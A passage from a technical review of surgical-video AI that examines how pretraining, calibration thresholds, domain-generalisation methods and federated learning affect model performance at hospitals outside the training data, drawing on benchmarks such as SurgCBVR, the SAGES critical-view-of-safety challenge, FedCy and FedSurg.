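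Gao and colleagues' results with another vision-language model suggest caution about such scores, because much of what looked like poor transfer between hospitals came from how the model processed video and how it was trained. The test used gallbladder operations from three unseen centres, with frames a second apart, and some questions required the model to locate an instrument in the last frame. Many video encoders merge each pair of consecutive frames into one set of features, so the model had to answer from a blend of two different pictures. Gao and colleagues gave the last frame its own features and also trained the model on new questions about the same training recordings. The overlap between the model's boxes around instruments and the correct ones rose from 33.9 to 72.5, without any training video from the unseen centres.

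### External drops for six frozen encoders

The closest thing to a comparison of initialisations at outside hospitals is a side experiment in *SurgCBVR* (November 2026), a benchmark by Eslami, Moradi and colleagues for finding similar clips in surgical archives. They froze six pretrained encoders and trained a small classifier on each one's features to recognise phases, using either Cholec80, from Strasbourg, or HeiChole, from Germany. They then tested each classifier on both datasets.

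The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of clips the classifier gets right in each phase, averaged across phases. Both datasets use the same six phases here. The average drops are calculated from the published scores, first for a classifier with one hidden layer and then for a linear one. SurgRec-MAE is the masked-reconstruction model from Lu and colleagues, and C3D is an older network trained on sports video.

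| Encoder | Pretraining material | Cholec80 labels: Cholec80 / HeiChole | HeiChole labels: HeiChole / Cholec80 | Average drop | Average drop, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | Sports video | 64.6 / 42.4 | 51.3 / 47.4 | 13.1 | 15.4 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 80.0 / 61.7 | 67.7 / 62.0 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | General video | 84.0 / 63.8 | 64.3 / 59.2 | 12.7 | 12.6 |
| V-JEPA 2 | General video | 81.5 / 61.7 | 67.6 / 63.7 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
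| PeskaVLP | Surgical video with narration | 83.0 / 57.5 | 66.1 / 65.5 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| SurgRec-MAE | Surgical video | 71.1 / 54.1 | 57.2 / 41.1 | 16.6 | 11.1 |

The two surgical encoders show no consistent advantage. SurgRec-MAE has the largest average drop with one classifier and the smallest with the other. With the hidden-layer classifier, PeskaVLP has the largest drop of any encoder when the labels come from Cholec80 (25.5 points) and the smallest when they come from HeiChole (0.6 points). The two datasets together have only 30 test operations, so differences of a few points between encoders mean little.

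The closest comparison of surgical and general pretraining is between SurgRec-MAE and VideoMAEv2, because both learned by masked reconstruction. VideoMAEv2 scored higher in all four combinations of labels and test, with either classifier. Any benefit from surgical video was too small to outweigh the other differences between the models, such as the amount of pretraining data and the training recipe.

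The main experiment tested the encoders without training a classifier. For a given clip, the program ranked the others by how similar their features were, and a match counted as correct if it showed the same phase in another patient. For gallbladder removal, PeskaVLP's mean average precision (mAP) was 45.9 within a dataset and 40.0 across the two datasets, while DINOv2 scored 31.4 and 27.8. PeskaVLP's lead was 14.5 points within a dataset and 12.2 across datasets, as its score dropped by 5.9 points and DINOv2's by 3.6.

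PeskaVLP scored higher at both places, but its drop was no smaller, although it also learned from text and uses a different network. Its lead disappeared when Eslami and colleagues used phase labels to train a small network on top of the features. VideoMAEv2 then scored 66.7 within a dataset and 53.9 across datasets, compared with 64.0 and 49.8 for PeskaVLP.

Accuracy dropped much more for cataract surgery. Eslami and colleagues used two collections, Cataract-LMM and Cataract-1K, whose phases have the same names. With the hidden-layer classifier, the average drop ranged from about 29 points for C3D to 47 for VideoMAEv2, which was among the best encoders when the training and test videos came from the same collection. In one direction of transfer between the collections, VideoMAEv2's accuracy fell from 71.7 to 30.0 per cent. Eslami and colleagues point to differences in recording equipment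 and in where the annotators placed the boundaries between phases.

### An experiment to isolate the initialisation

The six encoders differ in architecture, objective, size and pretraining data, so comparing their drops in performance can't isolate the effect of pretraining on surgical video. Studies that control these factors better haven't held out a hospital. Lu and colleagues, for example, split training and test data by video, which can leave videos from the same hospital in both sets.

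MultiBypass140 would suit the missing experiment, because the same two surgeons labelled both hospitals. A research group could run it in four steps:

1. Take one network with ImageNet weights and make two versions, one with further pretraining on surgical video and one with the same amount of further pretraining on everyday video. Keep the original as a third version. Exclude all video from Strasbourg and Bern.
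2. Fine-tune each version on the 40 Strasbourg training videos, then test it in Strasbourg and Bern. Repeat with the hospitals swapped.
3. Train each version on local labels too, to show what score is achievable at each hospital.
4. Repeat the runs with several random seeds, and run the same tests with a frozen encoder.

The version with everyday video tests whether a gain comes from surgical content or just from longer training. Excluding Strasbourg would rule out several of the main public datasets and many of the released surgical models. SurgVISTA's pretraining, for example, included bypass videos from both hospitals. Another version could add unlabelled video from the test site to measure how much a hospital gains by contributing such recordings.

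The experiment would need more test videos than Lavanchy and colleagues used. Phase F1 varied between videos with a standard deviation of 9.4 for their Strasbourg model at home and 12.0 in Bern. With 20 test videos at each hospital, the standard error of the drop is:

SE = √(9.4²/20 + 12.0²/20) ≈ 3.4 points

If the scores were independent, the difference between two initialisations' drops would have a standard error of about 4.8 points. Testing on all 70 Bern videos, which is possible because none are in the Strasbourg training set, would reduce this to about 3.6. Comparing the initialisations video by video should reduce it further, because some videos are hard for every model. Without that further reduction, pretraining would have to shrink the 41-point drop by about 7 points for the effect to be clearly distinguishable from noise. Even a clear result would apply to only one pair of hospitals,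 and another pair might differ more in cameras than in technique.

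## The critical view of safety across 54 institutions

Strasbourg and Bern are only two hospitals, so the drop between them may not be typical. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on 1,000 gallbladder videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries. The task was to assess the critical view of safety, and a wrong assessment could contribute to an injury.

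### Three conditions and two kinds of error

Surgeons check the critical view just before they clip and cut the cystic duct and artery. The first condition, clearing fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, reveals any duct or vessel hidden there. The second, detaching the lower third of the gallbladder, exposes the cystic plate, the liver surface where it was attached, so the surgeon can see whether anything else crosses that space. The third, a count of two tubes, means little without the first two, because a surgeon who counts two in uncleared tissue may have missed another.

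Some surgeons grade each condition from 0 to 2, and *Are YouTube Videos a Reliable Training Method for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy?* counts a total of 5 or 6 as satisfactory. If the total is lower, the surgeon should dissect further or bail out, for example by switching to open surgery or removing only part of the gallbladder. The raters in the SAGES challenge instead gave a yes or no for each condition.

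Wrongly rating the critical view as achieved is more dangerous than wrongly rating it as not achieved because of how bile duct injuries happen. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*, cite a 2003 analysis of 252 such injuries. In 97 per cent of them, the main cause was an illusion that made the common bile duct look like the cystic duct. A surgeon under that illusion already believes the anatomy is clear, and a false confirmation removes a reason to look again. A wrong "not achieved" usually leads to a second look or some extra dissection, though surgeons may start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms.

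Alapatt and colleagues cite the same analysis to claim that the critical view prevents over 97 per cent of major injuries, but a study that includes only injuries can't show how many a precaution prevents. The case for checking that surgeons achieve the view is still strong, because in the video audits that Mascagni and colleagues cite, they did so correctly in only 9 to 16 per cent of operations.

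### The videos and the split

SAGES, the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, received 1,419 donated videos, and the organisers kept 1,000. Each lasts 90 seconds and ends when the surgeon first clips the cystic duct or artery. Three raters from a pool of 20 judged each video independently, marking the three conditions every five seconds and once for the video as a whole. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 1.

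The organisers excluded operations in which the surgeon chose a bail-out procedure because conditions were unsafe, so some of the most difficult anatomy is missing. The raters' experience is also somewhat unclear, because the paper describes them as expert surgeons while a 2024 SAGES design document describes them all as surgical residents. Raters had to pass an exam, and 27 of 67 candidates passed.

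Teams trained on 700 videos from 23 countries, and the organisers tested their models on 300 hidden videos from 18 countries. The videos come from only 24 countries in total, so at least 17 of the 18 test countries also supplied training videos. The same eight camera vendors appear in both sets. The design document specified a balanced mix of such characteristics in training and test. The paper mentions no hospital held out from training.

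The challenge therefore doesn't measure how much performance drops at hospitals outside the training data. Its setup is closer to that of the joint model that Lavanchy and colleagues trained on both Strasbourg and Bern, but with far more varied data.

### Three scores

Each team submitted one model, which could use only the current and earlier frames, as it would have to during an operation. The organisers gave it three scores:

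- Mean average precision (mAP) takes the majority of the three raters as the right answer.
- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the model's probability and y is a target based on the raters' answers and confidence. Lower is better.
- The robustness score uses the mAP on ten subsets of the test videos, which differ in camera, country, use of a robot, special imaging and the raters' confidence. The organisers discard the lowest result and report the next lowest.

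The target for the Brier score is:

y = (1/3) Σ [0.5 + (lᵢ − 0.5)cᵢ], summed over the three raters

Here lᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and cᵢ is the rater's confidence. The target is 0.2 if all three raters answer "no" with a confidence of 0.6, and 0.4 if one of them answers "yes" instead.

The robustness score covers cameras and countries but not individual hospitals. Some subsets must be small, since only 34 test videos show robotic operations. As with the Sichuan videos, mAP could be lower on a subset just because fewer of its surgeons achieved the view.

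### How the rankings changed

Thirteen teams entered. The table gives each score with its rank in brackets. For the baseline, the organisers retrained a model from *Optimizing Latent Graph Representations of Surgical Scenes for Zero-Shot Domain Transfer*.

| Entry | Pretraining | mAP | Brier score | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | General images | 69.1 (1) | 0.058 (9) | 57.7 (3) |
| theator | General images | 68.9 (2) | 0.022 (1) | 58.1 (2) |
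| SDS-HD | General, and self-supervised surgical | 68.8 (3) | 0.024 (3) | 59.1 (1) |
| mmll | General, then labelled surgical | 64.3 (4) | 0.044 (7) | 56.3 (4) |
| TUE-VCA | Self-supervised surgical | 62.9 (5) | 0.052 (8) | 53.1 (5) |
| Pandas | General images | 61.5 (6) | 0.023 (2) | 51.7 (6) |
| Baseline | Labelled surgical | 59.1 | 0.124 | 50.6 |
| FightTumor | General images | 54.8 (7) | 0.102 (12) | 42.8 (8) |
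| Caresyntax | General images | 53.3 (8) | 0.086 (10) | 49.2 (7) |
| SRV-WEISS | Self-supervised and labelled surgical | 48.9 (9) | 0.033 (4) | 40.9 (10) |
| IRCV-URV | General images | 47.0 (10) | 0.101 (11) | 41.4 (9) |
| Transformers | Labelled surgical | 20.0 (11) | 0.038 (5) | 18.0 (11) |
| CVS HUST | General images | 16.0 (12) | 0.043 (6) | 11.7 (13) |
| HFUT-MedIA | General images | 14.3 (13) | 0.134 (13) | 13.7 (12) |

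The mAP and robustness rankings are almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The Brier ranking is different, with a correlation of only 0.38 with each of the others. Farm, from Stanford, ranked first on mAP but ninth on Brier score. Theator, the company behind the study by Bar and colleagues, won overall and ranked first or second on all three metrics.

The Brier ranking also put Transformers and CVS HUST ahead of Farm, although both ranked frames very poorly. This can happen because raters' average confidence on the test set was 0.58, which means even three "no" votes typically give a target of about 0.2. Farm trained its model on plain yes or no answers, and its probabilities were often well below the targets. A model that gives every frame a probability near the average target will never be far wrong, even if it can't tell a good view from a bad one, so a good Brier score is only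 useful alongside a good mAP.

Accuracy is even easier to misread. SAGES's *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025) credits the winner with about 96 per cent agreement with experts. In the challenge paper, Theator's model got all three conditions right in 75.6 per cent of frames, and its accuracy on single conditions was between 87.6 and 92.2 per cent. Even 90 per cent accuracy may mean little for the two-tubes condition. Judging by the weakest entry's mAP of about 10, always answering "no" would probably be about as accurate.

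Alapatt and colleagues describe the best models as approaching expert level because they clearly beat a "lower bound" for experts. That bound is the score of an imaginary rater who takes the minority side in every disagreement, which no real expert does. A fairer test would compare each rater, and the model, with the majority opinion of the other raters.

### Surgical and general pretraining in the entries

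Four of the top five entries on mAP, and four of the top five on robustness, used surgical data beyond the challenge's own. Alapatt and colleagues list this among the leaders' common traits, but the teams used the extra data for several kinds of training. Farm added labels from Endoscapes, and mmll used a detector trained on Endoscapes labels. Only SDS-HD and TUE-VCA used self-supervised surgical pretraining. SDS-HD, from the German Cancer Research Center, ran MoCo v2 on Cholec80, HeiChole and Endoscapes. TUE-VCA, from the Eindhoven group that built SurgeNet, ran DINO on SurgeNet and 680 hours of surgical video from YouTube.

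A third entry with self-supervised surgical pretraining, SRV-WEISS, started from EndoViT and came ninth on mAP and tenth on robustness. These three entries show no sign of an advantage over the others in either score. They average 60.2 on mAP and 51.0 on robustness, while the others average 59.8 and 51.0, excluding three with an mAP of 20 or less that seem to have failed for other reasons.

This is weak evidence against pretraining, and the top-five count is weak evidence for it, because the entries also differ in network, size, use of temporal information and number of models combined. SDS-HD's ensemble includes networks with and without surgical pretraining. Alapatt and colleagues found no statistically significant link between any design choice and robustness, but with 13 entries that differ in so many ways, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

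### Calibration at a new hospital

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. If fewer are, the model is overconfident. The challenge's Brier score differs slightly because it compares each probability with the raters' stated confidence as well as their votes.

Calibration can fail at a new hospital even when accuracy doesn't. In an invented example, a model classifies 100 frames at its home hospital and 100 at a new one, and gets 80 right at each. The new hospital's sharper camera makes the same features stand out more, which doubles the log-odds of every answer, where the log-odds of a probability p are log[p / (1 − p)].

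| Frames | Right at either hospital | Confidence at home | Confidence at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easier frames | 45 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 harder frames | 35 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| All 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The model is calibrated at its home hospital but overconfident at the new one. Its accuracy and mAP are unchanged, the latter because doubling the log-odds keeps the frames in the same order. But if the software showed an answer only when confidence was at least 0.8, it would show 50 answers at the home hospital, 5 of them wrong, and all 100 at the new hospital, 20 of them wrong.

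### Where the raters disagree

Operating-room software has to turn these probabilities into a decision, which is harder when experts disagree. In *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026), a video counts as sufficient if a majority of its three raters marked each condition as met. Of the 700 training videos, 495 were insufficient. In 135 of those (27 per cent), one rater had marked all three conditions as met. Xiang and colleagues call these videos disputed and the other 360 clear.

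Individual surgeons seem to apply fairly stable standards that differ from one surgeon to the next, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of this disagreement. In *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation*, three experts each rated 279 videos twice and agreed closely with their own earlier ratings (kappas of 0.83 to 0.92). The three surgeons who graded Endoscapes reached a kappa of only 0.38 with each other, though on different videos.

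Xiang and colleagues trained a recogniser on the SAGES videos, starting from DINOv3, and added a rule for when to confirm the view:

1. Each second, the program multiplies the probabilities of the three conditions and converts the product to log-odds.
2. It takes the lowest value from the last three seconds, so that a brief spike doesn't count.
3. If that value reaches a threshold, it confirms the view. Otherwise it abstains and asks the surgeon to verify.

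The standard way to choose the threshold is to allow false confirmations in 10 per cent of insufficient videos on average. On the test set, this rule wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 insufficient videos, close to the intended rate. The error rate was higher for disputed videos (8 of 39, or 21 per cent) than for clear ones (17 of 199, or 9 per cent). Five of the eight disputed videos wrongly confirmed had failed the two-tubes condition, the one most directly tied to cutting the wrong duct.

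A recogniser that has learned what experts look for will give its highest scores among insufficient videos to those that some experts would pass. With a fixed overall error rate, fewer errors on clear videos mean more on disputed ones:

overall rate = 0.27 × disputed rate + 0.73 × clear rate

If the overall rate stays at 10 per cent and the clear rate falls from 6 to 3 per cent, the disputed rate rises from 21 to 29 per cent. Xiang and colleagues prove that, under a simple model of how panels are drawn, reducing a recogniser's noise can't lower the disputed rate and may raise it. The evidence from real recognisers is less certain. Across 11 of them, accuracy and the disputed rate had a rank correlation of 0.89, with a confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.92.

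The proof assumes that panels are random draws from a larger pool. Xiang and colleagues caution that the challenge paper doesn't describe the assignment of raters as random, but the SAGES design document does.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Their alternative, certified confirmation, limits several error rates at once. It covers false confirmations among all insufficient videos, among disputed ones and within six camera-vendor and country groups. It also covers premature confirmations, which come before the raters' majority could see the view. The program starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step and for each group, it computes:

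p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ N)

Here n is the number of calibration videos in the group, N is the number the threshold would wrongly confirm, and α is the limit, set at 10 per cent. Bin(n, α) is the number of errors that would occur by chance if the true error rate were exactly 10 per cent. The program stops before p exceeds δ, also set at 10 per cent, in any group.

For the 135 disputed training videos, the threshold may allow at most eight errors. If the true error rate were 10 per cent, there would be eight or fewer errors 6.9 per cent of the time, and nine or fewer 12.2 per cent of the time. The rule therefore keeps the error rate in the calibration data to about 6 per cent, to be reasonably sure that it stays under 10 per cent later. Formally, it guarantees that, with probability at least 90 per cent over the choice of calibration videos, all the listed error rates are at most 10 per cent.

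Xiang and colleagues fixed both thresholds before they downloaded the test labels, and ran the test once.

| Test videos | Number | Confirmed by the standard rule | Confirmed by the certified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient, clear | 199 | 17 | 5 |
| Insufficient, disputed | 39 | 8 | 2 |
| Sufficient, confirmed on time | 62 | 22 | 6 |

Two errors in 39 is encouraging, but with so few videos the true rate could be as high as 15 per cent. The trade-off is that the system gives no confirmation in nine out of ten operations where the surgeon has achieved the view. Only about half of its confirmations are right (8 of 15, including two premature ones), because insufficient videos are much more common than sufficient ones. The guarantee limits how often an insufficient video gets a confirmation, and a surgeon could easily mistake that for how often a confirmation is wrong.

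### When a new hospital breaks the assumption

The guarantee assumes that new videos come from the same distribution as the calibration videos. Xiang and colleagues state that it doesn't extend to each future site. Their threshold was 0.66 in log-odds, and one disputed video peaked at 0.64. At a hospital whose camera doubled the log-odds, as in the invented example, that video would reach 1.28 and the system would confirm it. The system would also confirm any other insufficient video that had peaked above 0.33. The surgeon would get no warning from the rule that the error rate had changed.

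Some differences between hospitals are less harmful. If a new hospital differs only in its share of disputed videos, the error rate among those videos stays the same, though the overall rate changes. The challenge data happened to allow a test of this, since disputed videos made up 27 per cent of insufficient videos in training and 16 per cent in the test set.

Xiang and colleagues also removed each vendor or country from the calibration data in turn. In the groups they left out, the certified rule wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of disputed videos, compared with 21 per cent for the standard rule. This is the best evidence that the protection can carry over to a new place. But the recogniser had probably trained on other labelled videos from the same countries, because the groups were removed only from calibration, so a completely new hospital would be a harder test. The certified rule may also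 do worse on some familiar groups. It wrongly confirmed 5 of 36 insufficient test videos (14 per cent) from one camera vendor, though that could be chance.

A hospital could instead calibrate the threshold on its own videos. With these limits, it would need at least 22 disputed videos, and with only 22, no errors would be allowed. Disputed videos made up 19 per cent of the SAGES training set and 13 per cent of the test set, so finding 22 would take about 115 to 170 operations, each assessed by three raters. A limit of 1 per cent, which seems more suitable for a check before cutting, would need 230 disputed videos.

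### What an average score can hide in a pretraining study

Most pretraining studies of the critical view report a single mAP figure, such as the 5.9-point gain on Endoscapes. Xiang and colleagues compared seven recognisers on Endoscapes, and their results suggest where such gains may come from. The table compares the recogniser with the lowest mAP with a fine-tuned DINOv3. "Separation" is the chance that a sufficient video scores higher than an insufficient one of the given kind, so 0.50 is guessing. Both recognisers use the standard rule.

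| | ResNet-18, frozen | DINOv3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 28.4 | 42.9 |
| Separation from clear videos | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Separation from disputed videos | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Clear videos wrongly confirmed, of 89 | 8 | 4 |
| Disputed videos wrongly confirmed, of 20 | 3 | 6 |

The better model improved mostly on videos that every rater had rejected and made more errors on the disputed ones. These numbers are small, and 18 of the 20 disputed cases depend on one lenient rater. Still, a gain from surgical pretraining could follow the same pattern, and mAP alone wouldn't show it.

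Researchers running a pretraining study could check this with little extra work if they have the separate votes. For each initialisation, they would choose a threshold at the label source, keep it fixed at the test site, and report calibration and false confirmations there alongside mAP. The threshold stays fixed because a hospital without labels can't choose a new one. Many datasets don't allow the full check. For Cholec80-CVS, for example, Ríos and colleagues had one team grade each video and settle doubtful cases by discussion, so there are no independent votes to compare.

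The SAGES data include the separate votes and coded labels for country and camera vendor, so researchers could use them to compare surgical and ImageNet initialisations with whole countries left out of both fine-tuning and calibration. Surgical pretraining might make the model less overconfident in a new country without changing its average score, a benefit that the published comparisons could not have detected.

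## Experiments on adapting a model to a new hospital

If a model performs poorly on a hospital's video, the hospital can ask for one designed to handle unfamiliar video, which requires no data from the hospital. It can also supply unlabelled recordings, label a few operations, or train a model jointly with other hospitals. Any of these can make performance worse, and a hospital without labelled test videos cannot directly check whether this has happened.

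### Training a model for unseen hospitals

*RobustSurg* presents a segmentation network that tries to keep information about anatomy and instruments while discarding the look of a particular hospital's video. It adds three operations to a ResNet-50:

1. Instance normalisation gives each channel of the features the same mean and spread within every image. This removes much of the colour and contrast, but also some information about the tissue.
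2. Restitution puts part of the lost information back. If F is the original feature map and F̃ the normalised one, the network computes F⁺ = F̃ + α(F − F̃), where it learns a weight α for each channel.
3. Selective whitening compares the image with a copy whose colours the program has altered. It measures how each pair of channels varies together in both versions and treats the pairs that change most as style. An extra loss pushes those values towards zero.

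The developers trained the network on CholecSeg8k, from Strasbourg. To test it at other hospitals, they created HeiCholeSeg by annotating 150 frames from one HeiChole operation at Salem Hospital and 150 from one at Sinsheim. The table gives the mean intersection over union (the Jaccard index averaged over classes). Only eight of the 13 classes are scored in HeiCholeSeg, so the Strasbourg figures are recalculated for the same eight.

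| Model | Strasbourg | Outside centre 1 | Outside centre 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ (standard network) | 93.61 | 44.48 | 40.96 |
| RobustSurg | 95.10 | 48.55 | 50.40 |

The external drop shrinks from 49.1 to 46.6 points at the first centre and from 52.7 to 44.7 at the second, and scores improve at every centre. But a score near 50 is still poor, being little more than half the Strasbourg score.

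The Strasbourg scores are probably too high for both models. The developers split CholecSeg8k at random, and if they split it by frame, near-identical frames from one operation ended up in both training and test. Each outside centre also contributed only one operation, so a low score there could reflect a difficult hospital or a difficult patient. The gain also depends on the network. At the second centre it was 15.7 points with MobileNetv2 and 5.5 with ShuffleNetv2, two smaller networks, because the standard versions' scores differed widely while both RobustSurg versions scored about 50.

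The method depends on differences between hospitals resembling the colour changes used in training. A second experiment supports this interpretation. The developers trained on polyp images taken under white light and tested on images taken under narrow-band light, which changes the colours drastically. The method reduced the performance drop from 17.1 points to 3.4. Hospitals also differ in their instruments and camera angles, which colour changes don't imitate.

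RobustSurg needs about 5 per cent more computing time per frame. A better average can also hide a worse result on one structure. At the second centre, IBN-Net, an older method that also uses instance normalisation, raised the mean by 3.5 points but lowered the gallbladder score from 25.9 to 19.5. RobustSurg got worse at outlining fat at both centres, which matters for the critical view of safety. Neither outside dataset has scores for the cystic duct, the most important structure, so the effect on it is unknown.

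### Unlabelled video from the hospital

A hospital with unlabelled recordings of its surgeries could use them to continue a model's self-supervised pretraining. This assumes that the local video contains something useful that the original pretraining lacked, and that later training on labels from elsewhere won't erase what the model learned from it. The hospital would also need the developer's help, because changing the encoder means retraining the part that turns its features into predictions, using the original labelled videos.

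Pezold, Kurylec and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging generic foundation models for multimodal surgical data analysis*, tested continued pretraining with V-JEPA. They started with a model trained on two million videos, mostly of everyday activities, and continued pretraining it on 343 hours of surgical video, which took 12 hours on four high-end chips. They then froze the encoder and trained a small added part to recognise surgical phases in HeiCo, a set of videos of 30 bowel operations from Heidelberg.

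Accuracy rose from 62 to 64 per cent, and the average Jaccard index from 37 to 38. Only six HeiCo videos remained for testing, and Pezold and colleagues report one result for each encoder, so a 2-point gain could easily be due to chance.

About 75 of the 343 hours came from HeiCo, including all the labelled training videos. The rest showed gallbladder and gastric bypass operations from Strasbourg and Bern. Because the labels and the test videos also came from HeiCo, the experiment doesn't measure performance at a hospital without labels. The group also didn't pretrain on the Heidelberg video alone, which would have shown how much of the gain came from local video.

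Their second dataset was 55 liver operations from their own collection, which they had left out of pretraining. They used both encoders to predict complications from these operations. Continued pretraining raised accuracy from 59 to 70 per cent, but the Jaccard index for patients who had complications fell from 19 to 13, so accuracy alone would have made the change look like an improvement. Even 70 per cent was poor, since always predicting "no complications" would have been right for 83 per cent of the test video.

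In other experiments, further pretraining on the matching procedure made almost no difference to SurgeNet, and continued pretraining on cataract video made DINOv3 worse. Such harm would not be detectable from the pretraining loss, which can keep falling while the features become less useful for the task.

Test-time adaptation goes further and adjusts the finished model while it is in use. The simplest version recalculates the averages inside the network's normalisation layers from the incoming frames. Another version changes some of the weights to reduce the entropy of the model's answers:

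H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to answer j

Neither version needs labels or the original training data, so a hospital could in principle run either one on its own. Lowering the entropy assumes that the model's best guess is usually right. If the guess is wrong, the same update makes the model more confident in its mistake. Surgical video adds another problem because its frames arrive in order. During a 15-minute dissection, every incoming frame belongs to the same phase, and a model that adapts too quickly could learn to predict that phase for every frame. Its confidence would rise as this happened, so the failure would look like successful adaptation.

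### A few local labels

Training on a few labelled operations from the target hospital can work better than training on more from elsewhere. In *Federated Cycling (FedCy)*, Kassem, Alapatt and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50, starting from ImageNet weights, on 40 labelled gallbladder operations from Strasbourg. Its phase F1 averaged 47.8 at four hospitals in Italy. Models trained on 13 operations from a single Italian hospital, with six more for validation, averaged 61.9 when tested at that hospital. Adding a network that models the order of frames raised the averages to 58.4 and 69.3, respectively.

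Those local models started from scratch on the task. A hospital could instead fine-tune the outside model, as Bar and colleagues did with 200 local videos, or start from weights pretrained on surgical video, which help most when labels are scarce. Semi-supervised training also reduces the labelling needed, by learning from unlabelled operations alongside a few labelled ones. *SemiVT-Surge* (2025) matched a fully supervised model on Cholec80 with a quarter of the labels, although the labelled and test videos came from the same hospital.

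The main drawback is that labelling takes experts' time. The hospital also has to follow the developer's labelling rules if it wants to combine its labels with the developer's. But it can hold back some labelled videos to compare the model's performance before and after adaptation, which none of the label-free methods allows.

### Joint training without sharing video

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their recordings. Federated learning lets them train one model while the video stays where it is:

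1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own video for a short time.
3. The hospitals send back the changed weights.
4. The server averages them, w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ, where wₖ is hospital k's weights and nₖ/n is its share of the data.
5. The server sends out the average, and the cycle repeats.

This simple version, federated averaging, assumes that the average of several good models is also a good model, which becomes less likely as the hospitals' videos differ more. It also gives the largest hospital the most influence, so the joint model may improve on average while getting worse for a small hospital.

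In FedCy, Strasbourg has labels and the four Italian hospitals have only video. Strasbourg trains on its phase labels, with an extra contrastive loss that pushes the features of different phases apart. The Italian hospitals use temporal cycle consistency, which matches a frame from one clip to the closest frame in another clip, then matches that frame back to the first clip. The loss is low when the second match returns to the original frame, which is more likely if the features track the progress of the operation. The server averages the hospitals' encoders but takes the final classifier from Strasbourg alone.

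Kassem and colleagues also tested every model on six operations from a Munich hospital that was not in the training data. They scored the models by F1 on single frames.

| Training | Strasbourg | Four Italian hospitals | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg labels only | 69.4 | 47.8 | 34.4 |
| Self-supervised pretraining at all five, then Strasbourg labels | 71.4 | 53.5 | 38.9 |
| FedCy | 71.0 | 56.9 | 39.0 |
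| Labels at all five, federated averaging | 74.0 | 63.7 | 42.9 |
| Labels at all five, pooled video | 72.5 | 68.5 | 46.5 |

The first two rows come closer to isolating the effect of pretraining on the external drop than Eslami and colleagues' comparison of six encoders. Both models start from ImageNet weights and use the same Strasbourg labels, but one is first pretrained on unlabelled video from all five hospitals. Pretraining raises the score by 2.1 points in Strasbourg and 5.7 in Italy, so the drop shrinks from 21.5 points to 17.9. The score rises at all four Italian hospitals, by 0.9 to 9.1 points. With the network that follows the order of frames, the drop shrinks by a similar amount, from 19.9 points to 16.0.

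This is evidence that pretraining can reduce the drop at hospitals that contribute unlabelled video. The evidence is weaker for hospitals that contribute no video. Pretraining gained 4.4 points in Munich and reduced the drop from 34.9 to 32.6 points, but a difference of 2.3 points on six operations means little.

Other ways of using the Italian video failed. FixMatch, which trains a model on its own confident predictions, scored 47.3 in Italy, slightly below the model that had never seen Italian video. This result is a reason for caution about test-time methods that reward confidence. FedMatch, an earlier federated method, reduced the drop from Strasbourg to Italy to 16.0 points, but only because the Strasbourg score fell to 63.8 while the Italian average didn't improve.

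### Federated self-supervised pretraining

Hospitals could also use federated learning to build a general surgical encoder without labels. *Federated EndoViT* (Kirchner, Jenke and colleagues, 2025) uses nine endoscopic datasets to represent nine hospitals. It compares a masked autoencoder pretrained with federated learning, with 75 per cent of each image hidden, to one trained on the pooled data.

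Federated averaging failed. Out of 256 image patches, it reconstructed 25 with a squared error below 0.1, compared with 126 for pooled training. FedSAM, a method that looks for weights that still work after a small disturbance, reached 112. Each hospital minimises the worst loss within a short distance ρ of its weights:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Averaging moves every hospital's weights, so weights that tolerate small changes are more likely to survive it.

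After fine-tuning on all of CholecSeg8k, the federated encoder scored 67.4 and the pooled one 67.5 at low resolution. At high resolution, they scored 66.0 and 67.8. With all the labelled videos, the federated encoder scored much higher at recognising surgical actions, 40.8 to 31.3, but something may have gone wrong with the pooled model, because it scored 33.2 with only eight of those videos.

The results suggest that pretraining can still work when video stays in separate hospitals. They don't measure the drop in performance at an external hospital, because the labels and test videos for these two tasks come from Strasbourg. A hospital joining such a project would need suitable hardware and staff to run it. The reconstruction error, which requires no labels, would reveal a complete failure like that of federated averaging, but not a smaller drop in performance on a particular task.

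### The FedSurg challenge

*Federated Learning for Surgical Vision in Appendicitis Classification* (Kirchner, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition that tested federated models at a hospital outside the training group. The models graded appendix inflammation from 0 to 5, using 100 seconds of video. Three German hospitals supplied 153 training videos, and a fourth supplied 29 for testing only. The organisers kept all the data on one server and simulated the exchange between hospitals.

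Three teams submitted complete entries, and the organisers added baselines. In swarm learning, the hospitals train jointly by exchanging weights directly, without a permanent central server. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, here about 1 per cent of the network. The table gives F1 averaged over the six grades. The last column gives the average for models adapted to each of the three training hospitals and tested at that same hospital.

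| Model | Pretraining | Input | Held-out hospital | Training hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled baseline | General images | Video | 26.3 | 23.5 (trained separately at each) |
| Santhi | Everyday video | Video | 23.0 | 15.4 |
| Swarm baseline | General images | Video | 19.0 | 17.8 |
| ViViT with LoRA | Everyday video | Video | 15.9 | 21.5 |
| EndoViT with LoRA | Endoscopic images | Single frames | 9.2 | 8.7 |
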